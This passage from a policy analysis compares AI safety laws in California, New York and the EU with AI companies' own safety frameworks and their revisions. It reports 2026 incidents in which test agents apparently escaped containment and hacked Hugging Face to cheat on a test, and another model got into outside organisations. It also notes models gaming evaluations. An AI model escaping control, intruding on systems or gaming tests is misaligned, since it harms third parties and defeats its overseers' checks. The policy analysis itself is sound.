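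In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project said the older framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that a model escapes human direction.

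This complaint is much easier to check than the February one, because anyone can search a system card for a risk tier. OpenAI's best defence may be that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. That would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments under their frameworks. Unless OpenAI broke its framework by not assigning tiers, it had to publish a summary of the results, at least for catastrophic risks.

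OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This looks like a mild case of decoupling, in which a company uses one document to satisfy the law and another to guide its work. Unusually, though, the document for regulators seems to commit OpenAI to more than the working one does, at least on loss of control.

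If the attorney general doesn't enforce a promise this specific, developers will have less reason to avoid making precise promises, but also less reason to keep them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. It was the most serious known incident of the law's first year, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

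The definition of a critical safety incident makes this unsurprising. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. The category for deceptive models comes closest, but it requires proof both that a model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk was materially higher. The legislature had narrowed the definition to satisfy the bill's opponents, removing some incidents that caused no actual harm. Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

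OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. SB 53 currently sets almost no minimum content, and these changes would add some.

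OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and its new support for more regulation may also serve its interests. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the extra costs could protect established companies from newer competitors, but he also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This concern about competitors would matter less if the new duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does.

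Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

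SB 53 was designed to prevent developers from breaking their own policies and misleading the public, but the title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The older laws have practical advantages. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what a company chose to promise.

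### How much the state can verify

ARI mainly objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. Both accusations against OpenAI came from an outside group, a small nonprofit that compared published documents. A watchdog can notice a missing risk tier this way but can't tell whether a company ran a test properly.

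Bonta's lawsuit suggests that even a formal investigation may not reveal much. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint also says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the state struggled to get basic facts about a known attack, and would probably find it even harder to discover a broken promise that caused no visible harm.

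ARI also objects that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, and that the act doesn't require it to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. The act does require companies to follow their frameworks, which partly answers the second objection, but only if the company has promised in its framework to address such a risk.

Supporters present the law as a modest start. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described the July 2025 version of the bill as a "trust, but verify" approach. The legislature then removed the bill's strongest form of verification, independent audits. The audits would not have started until 2030, so removing them has made no practical difference so far.

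*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policies, that waiting could leave the public exposed, and that a law requiring companies to disclose what they do can produce evidence for better rules later. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

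The supporters' most persuasive point, which ARI also accepts, is that SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026, OpenAI could have answered the Midas Project by saying that its framework was voluntary, but now it has to argue that it complied. That gives outsiders some leverage even without a fine, although a company can still reduce that leverage by making less specific promises.

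The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. ARI calls the law a good first step for California and objects mainly to using it as a national standard. Ziosi and her co-authors want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both positions imply that the state can't verify very much under the present law.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. These will be the first official evidence about the law, and they will contain only anonymised, combined information. The first incident report may leave out the Hugging Face attack, because the state decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

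## New York and the European Union: safety frameworks overseen by a regulator

California relies on its attorney general to find out whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. New York and the European Union each give a regulator ongoing responsibility for checking this. New York's regulator will mostly collect information, and companies there choose the contents of their frameworks much as they do in California. The European Commission can test models itself and impose large fines. Its code of practice sets out the steps a company must follow to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

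### What New York requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments that aligned it with California's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act's safety framework requirement applies to the same large developers as California's.

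The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics as California's act, from capability thresholds and outside assessors to the risks of a company's own use of its models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical. New York's wording is slightly firmer because a developer must describe these topics "in detail", a phrase that California's act lacks. That requirement could help the attorney general challenge a framework that covers a topic in one line, but it doesn't set a level of safety.

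As in California, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### The new office and what it may demand

The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's addresses, contacts and major owners. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

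Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline would probably not have changed whether the Hugging Face attack was reported, because New York copied California's definition of an incident and California decided that the attack did not meet it.

The office may be able to do more through its power to make rules. It can require further reporting or publication, including details after an incident and a copy of each framework. A rule on what counts as describing something "in detail" might come close to setting minimum content for frameworks. But the act gives the office no express power to reject a weak framework or to demand a particular safeguard. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

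The White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but both states' laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

### The limit on release that New York dropped

The bill the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have required developers to put safeguards in place and show state officials their unredacted safety protocols on request.

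Under the ban, a developer could have followed its own protocol perfectly and still broken the law by releasing a dangerous model.

When she signed the bill, Hochul objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the original article and dropped its ban. The new article does not expressly entitle the new office to see unredacted frameworks, although developers must keep the redacted passages for five years. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), earlier versions had set fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

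Hochul's objection about specificity had some merit, because no AI model has caused a disaster on this scale and developers would have had little basis for judging which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But courts regularly apply standards of reasonable care in negligence cases, and the legislature could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban. The amended act is more specific about documents, but it sets no limit on how risky a model may be. To release a new model in New York, a large developer must have filed its disclosure statement, paid its share of the office's costs and published a report on the model.

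### How the EU arrives at a framework

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

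The requirement for a safety framework comes from a code of practice, not from the act, which doesn't mention one. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance. The code's chapter on safety and security, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns the act's general duties into ten commitments. The first is to adopt, follow and update a "state-of-the-art" framework.

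In California and New York, a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising little. In the EU, a company can be fined for failing to meet the AI Act's duties, so one that promises little must still assess and reduce systemic risk. But the act states these duties in broad terms, so the Commission may have to argue about what counts as enough.

### Following one risk through the code

The code specifies part of how a company must handle a risk, such as a model helping people carry out large cyberattacks, and lets the company decide the rest.

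| Step | What the code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Every signatory must examine cyber offence, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add, and which attack scenarios to study |
| Test the model | Tests must be state of the art and get as much out of the model as real attackers could; outside evaluators normally take part | Which tests to run, and which evaluators to use |
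| Estimate the risk | The estimate must cover both probability and severity | Whether to give a number or a word such as "moderate" |
| Set risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, and which safeguards it calls for |
| Judge the risk | The company must apply its criteria with a safety margin and justify the result | How large the margin is, and how much risk to accept |
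| Decide on release | The model may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Which restrictions or safeguards to add before judging the risk again |

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 simulated break-ins and starts its high-risk tier at 50 successes. The model succeeds 44 times. If the company adds a safety margin of five, it treats the result as 49 and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. If it adds ten, the result is 54, and the model needs whatever extra safeguards the framework lists for that tier. A second company could start its tier at 80 and release the same model with ordinary safeguards under either margin.

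The code requires both companies to write down a measurable threshold and explain it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it does not settle which company is right. By the time of release, the company must normally give the office a report with its full justification, the test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a safeguard that depended on long-range autonomy, which the company had no definitive way to measure. Requiring measurable tiers is meant to address this kind of problem, although a company can still choose a measure that misses the danger.

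CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the tiers in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. This is somewhat optimistic, because a signatory may update its framework if it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The new version must still be state of the art, so a company would struggle to defend an obvious weakening, but it could still weaken the framework in subtle ways.

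The code's security requirements come closest to prescribing minimum content. For example, signatories must isolate models in sandboxes (closed environments that the models should not be able to leave) and check at least every six months who and what has access to unreleased models. But a company may replace even these measures with others that achieve the same aim.

Companies can also start from a template. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published one based mainly on the code. Another METR version, based on an earlier draft, includes sample wording for a cyber tier, which a model reaches when it can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this wording. If every company copied it anyway, it would become the rule in practice, as Ohio's model policy did in some school districts. That might be an improvement if companies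 would otherwise set a tier that no model was likely to reach.

The EU's regulator will receive much more information than New York's, but the public may receive less. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A group such as the Midas Project, which found its evidence against OpenAI by comparing published documents, would have less published material to compare.

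### Who signed the code

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all of the act's duties. According to the European Commission (2025), signatories can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, and suggests that they compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The code is therefore likely to serve as the benchmark even for companies that reject it.

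### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedure, under which the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and must let the company respond before imposing a fine.

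It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff to use these powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

The first known requests for information went to selected developers by early September and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked other organisations. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside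 organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. California's attorney general has complained of much the same problem with OpenAI. The Commission has a stronger remedy, because it can fine a company for failing to answer a formal request properly.

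Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

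Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act largely exempts research. Recital 25, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the same explanation.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a disagreement, reported by Euronews, over whether the act covers AI that escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one its developer has put into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with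 Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

For an unreleased model, the wording favours Scannell, because the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on whether it has done harm. The Commission has a better case if one of the escaped models was already on the market, or if the escape exposed weak risk management that also affected released models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

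The code also offers the Commission some support. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess risks throughout a model's development, including before release, and to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days. Such a commitment would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's definition. But a voluntary code can't extend the act to activities that the act exempts. If Scannell is right, the EU has the most demanding framework rules of the three but cannot enforce them during the stage when both escapes happened.

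The gap may matter more as models improve. The European Commission said its scientific panel discussed loss-of-control incidents at a special meeting on 9 October. Euronews reported that the panel's experts worried that many incidents might go unreported.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one for the leading AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

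The power to block training would go well beyond the rules in New York or the EU. Under the code of practice, a company should stop if it finds a risk unacceptable, but the company makes that judgement first. Under Amodei's outline, the government could overrule the company, even before the model existed. This would also close much of the gap over testing, because the law would apply whether or not a model was on the market.

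David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic is one of the richest AI developers and could afford evaluators and assessments that a smaller rival could not. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of sales for a company with annual sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with $50 million.

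The usual reply to this objection is to exempt small companies, and New York's $500 million revenue threshold exempts the second company from the framework duty. The EU's threshold depends on computing power rather than revenue, so the objection is stronger there, although the code lets smaller companies report in less detail. Under Amodei's plan, a waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, which could help competitors catch up. But a government could use the power to block training as easily against a challenger as against the leader. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine each rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce risk.

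### Whether detailed rules age too quickly

The other general objection to detailed rules is that AI will soon make them obsolete. The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations is already an example. It covered only a handful of models when the act passed, but by July 2025 the code's lead drafters were warning that it might cover hundreds within a few years. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. A company could then face duties designed for the most dangerous models because it had trained a model that was by then ordinary.

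To keep the code up to date, the drafters recommended reviewing it roughly every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The code also ties many duties to the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what companies generally accept as best practice. If one developer finds a better way to test models for cyberattack skills, others may have to adopt it even if the code hasn't been amended. This creates uncertainty, because a company and the Commission can disagree about what the state of the art is.

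Some requirements also stay useful longer than others. A fixed test score may be useless within a year, but a duty to use outside evaluators, or to report a cyberattack within five days, can remain useful through several generations of models. Leaving out details does not keep a law up to date. The AI Act's short, general exemption for testing became a problem within two years because its drafters assumed that a model could do little harm before its release.

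## What AI companies have put in their safety frameworks

AI developers began writing safety frameworks about two years before any law called for one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks too. Twelve did, but six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not when researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compiled their list.

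This voluntary period is useful for judging the laws because it shows what companies promised when nobody could fine them for breaking their promises. Some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examines in detail what the twelve documents commit companies to do. The researchers adapted risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, in four groups:

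- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet
- analysing risks, which includes setting a maximum acceptable risk and measurable warning signs
- reducing risks, through security, safeguards against misuse and measures to keep models under control
- governance, meaning who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks

Each group of criteria counts for a quarter of the total score. On most criteria, a framework received one of seven scores, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A score of 50% meant a reasonably structured approach with important gaps. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it will accept from each kind of risk, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will", as in the scoring of school wellness policies. After the first scoring,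 two more researchers checked the scores for consistency across companies. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can see which passage lowered its score.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
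| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
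| Best existing practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row adds up the highest score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied Amazon's description of its security, OpenAI's internal advisory group, G42's yearly outside audits and the best entry on every other criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So most companies could promise much more just by copying what others have already put in their frameworks.

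The frameworks are strongest on how a company decides whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They are much weaker on what would prevent a release. Most describe thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

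No company scored above 10% for numerical standards that its safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research the companies hope to do. None of the companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

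The SaferAI researchers suggest these gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, so AI companies could adopt them now, but most haven't. Eight of the twelve frameworks mention no executive responsible for risk. Even the frameworks' combined best practices score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to set a sensible limit on the chance of an AI disaster. If that is right, a legislature that wanted to raise the minimum content could require governance measures immediately, but it would not yet have a scientific basis for a numerical limit on risk.

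The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related obstacle. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. A precise threshold is of little use if the test score is misleading. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks".

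### What the grades can't show

A company with excellent safeguards would score badly if its framework were short, and a long, detailed framework would score well even if the company did not follow it. As an example of the second problem, SaferAI's researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them.

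The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could earn points for a clear capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. Inspectors faced the same problem with meat plants' hazard plans.

The combined score of 54% may also be too generous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise yearly audits or a powerful risk committee without expecting the promise to burden it much. The 54% therefore reflects what companies are willing to write, including some commitments that have not been tested.

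The low scores are relative to a benchmark from industries with decades of practice, which the researchers call aspirational. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the danger is uncontrolled. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, to write its framework. This gave G42 an advantage, because the criteria build on SaferAI's earlier proposal for managing AI risk.

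AI Lab Watch, which rates much more than frameworks, ranks the companies differently. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta had the firmer framework, but Google DeepMind did better on other indicators, such as safety research. SaferAI's ranking is more relevant to a regulator enforcing written promises, while AI Lab Watch's is probably a better guide for someone deciding whose model to trust.

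### Commitments that loosened before the laws had force

Two companies revised their frameworks in 2025 while the SaferAI team was working, so the team could score them before and after the changes. xAI's February draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but under the August version xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "may notify". The August version left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

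Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025, under the headline "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The second version had a threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The third compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also replaces the three internal councils that the second version made responsible for decisions with an "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can simplify a public document while tightening its internal practice. Google DeepMind did not explain the changes well enough for an outsider to tell whether it had done so.

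The timing fits the worry that companies promise less when a promise is about to become enforceable. California's SB 53 was before the legislature when xAI made its changes, and the EU's duties for advanced models had just begun. But companies were loosening commitments before that. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and in the entry for October 2024, before SB 53 existed, it admits several lapses. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

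That small episode shows a benefit and a drawback of precise promises. Anthropic could identify the lapse only because its policy contained a date, but the company then chose a date that was easier to meet, for a plausible reason.

Several companies also measure their risk against that of their competitors. Google DeepMind added such a provision in the third version of its framework, and Meta's framework counts only threats that its model would "uniquely enable". Such provisions can let standards fall without any company breaking a rule. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows its model to be at most 10% riskier than the other's latest, the tenth release could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from. The argument for these provisions is that a company with fixed limits may fall behind a less careful rival. Anthropic relied on that argument when it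 rewrote its policy in 2026.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's framework scored highest in the SaferAI study and is also the clearest case of a working policy that changed after SB 53 took effect. The executive summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

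| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold: a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | One threshold: a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
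| Proof of safety at that threshold | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Protection from state-backed thieves | Planned for a later tier that Anthropic never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
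| Public reporting | Summaries of test results | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models |

The new version of Anthropic's framework is more precise about what the company must report but less strict about when it must hold back a model. An outsider can tell whether Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on time, but would find it much harder to show that the company should have held back a model, because it now promises to do so only in narrow circumstances. For example, if Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it is ahead.

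Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that some of the old requirements may be impossible for a single company to meet. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

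The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about the same difficulty.

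*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes another of Anthropic's reasons. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Coglianese and Lazer predicted this kind of behaviour in firms that must act on whatever their planning reveals.

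Anthropic replaced a commitment on automated research just as it was becoming hard to keep. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the first threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had done some of the work that crossing the first threshold would have required, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 along with the February announcement.

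The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also reacted rather negatively at first, but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

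That preference is reasonable, but it underestimates the effect a pause commitment has before anyone has to pause. A manager who wants to launch early has to explain why the company should break a public promise. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect, because the need to meet its own standard pushed it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025. Williams and Freund accept that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting.

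Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months. Some changes strengthened outside control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced the number of employees who can check the company's work. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance, while in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some details are too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

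Version 3.4 also changed the meaning of the research threshold. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and would now have slowed to 5 without help from AI. If AI tools bring it back up to 10, they have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. The company argues that the threshold is meant to detect a sudden acceleration, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect one. This reading is defensible, but it means AI could take over a large share of AI research without triggering the safeguards.

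### One document for the law, another for the work

Anthropic did not have to justify any of these revisions under SB 53, because it does not use the Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

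The same announcement praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment, explaining the decision at length. The legal duty to follow a published framework didn't protect the best-known promise in the industry, because it was in the voluntary document.

OpenAI also has a document for regulators that is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. This arrangement lets a company try out ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it misses one. The disadvantage for the public is that the enforceable document may not be the one that guides the company's decisions.

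The law seems to have affected which risks the companies write about. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation, though they suggest the company may now think these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's compliance framework, as the company described it in December, covers both. The company could hardly leave them out, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

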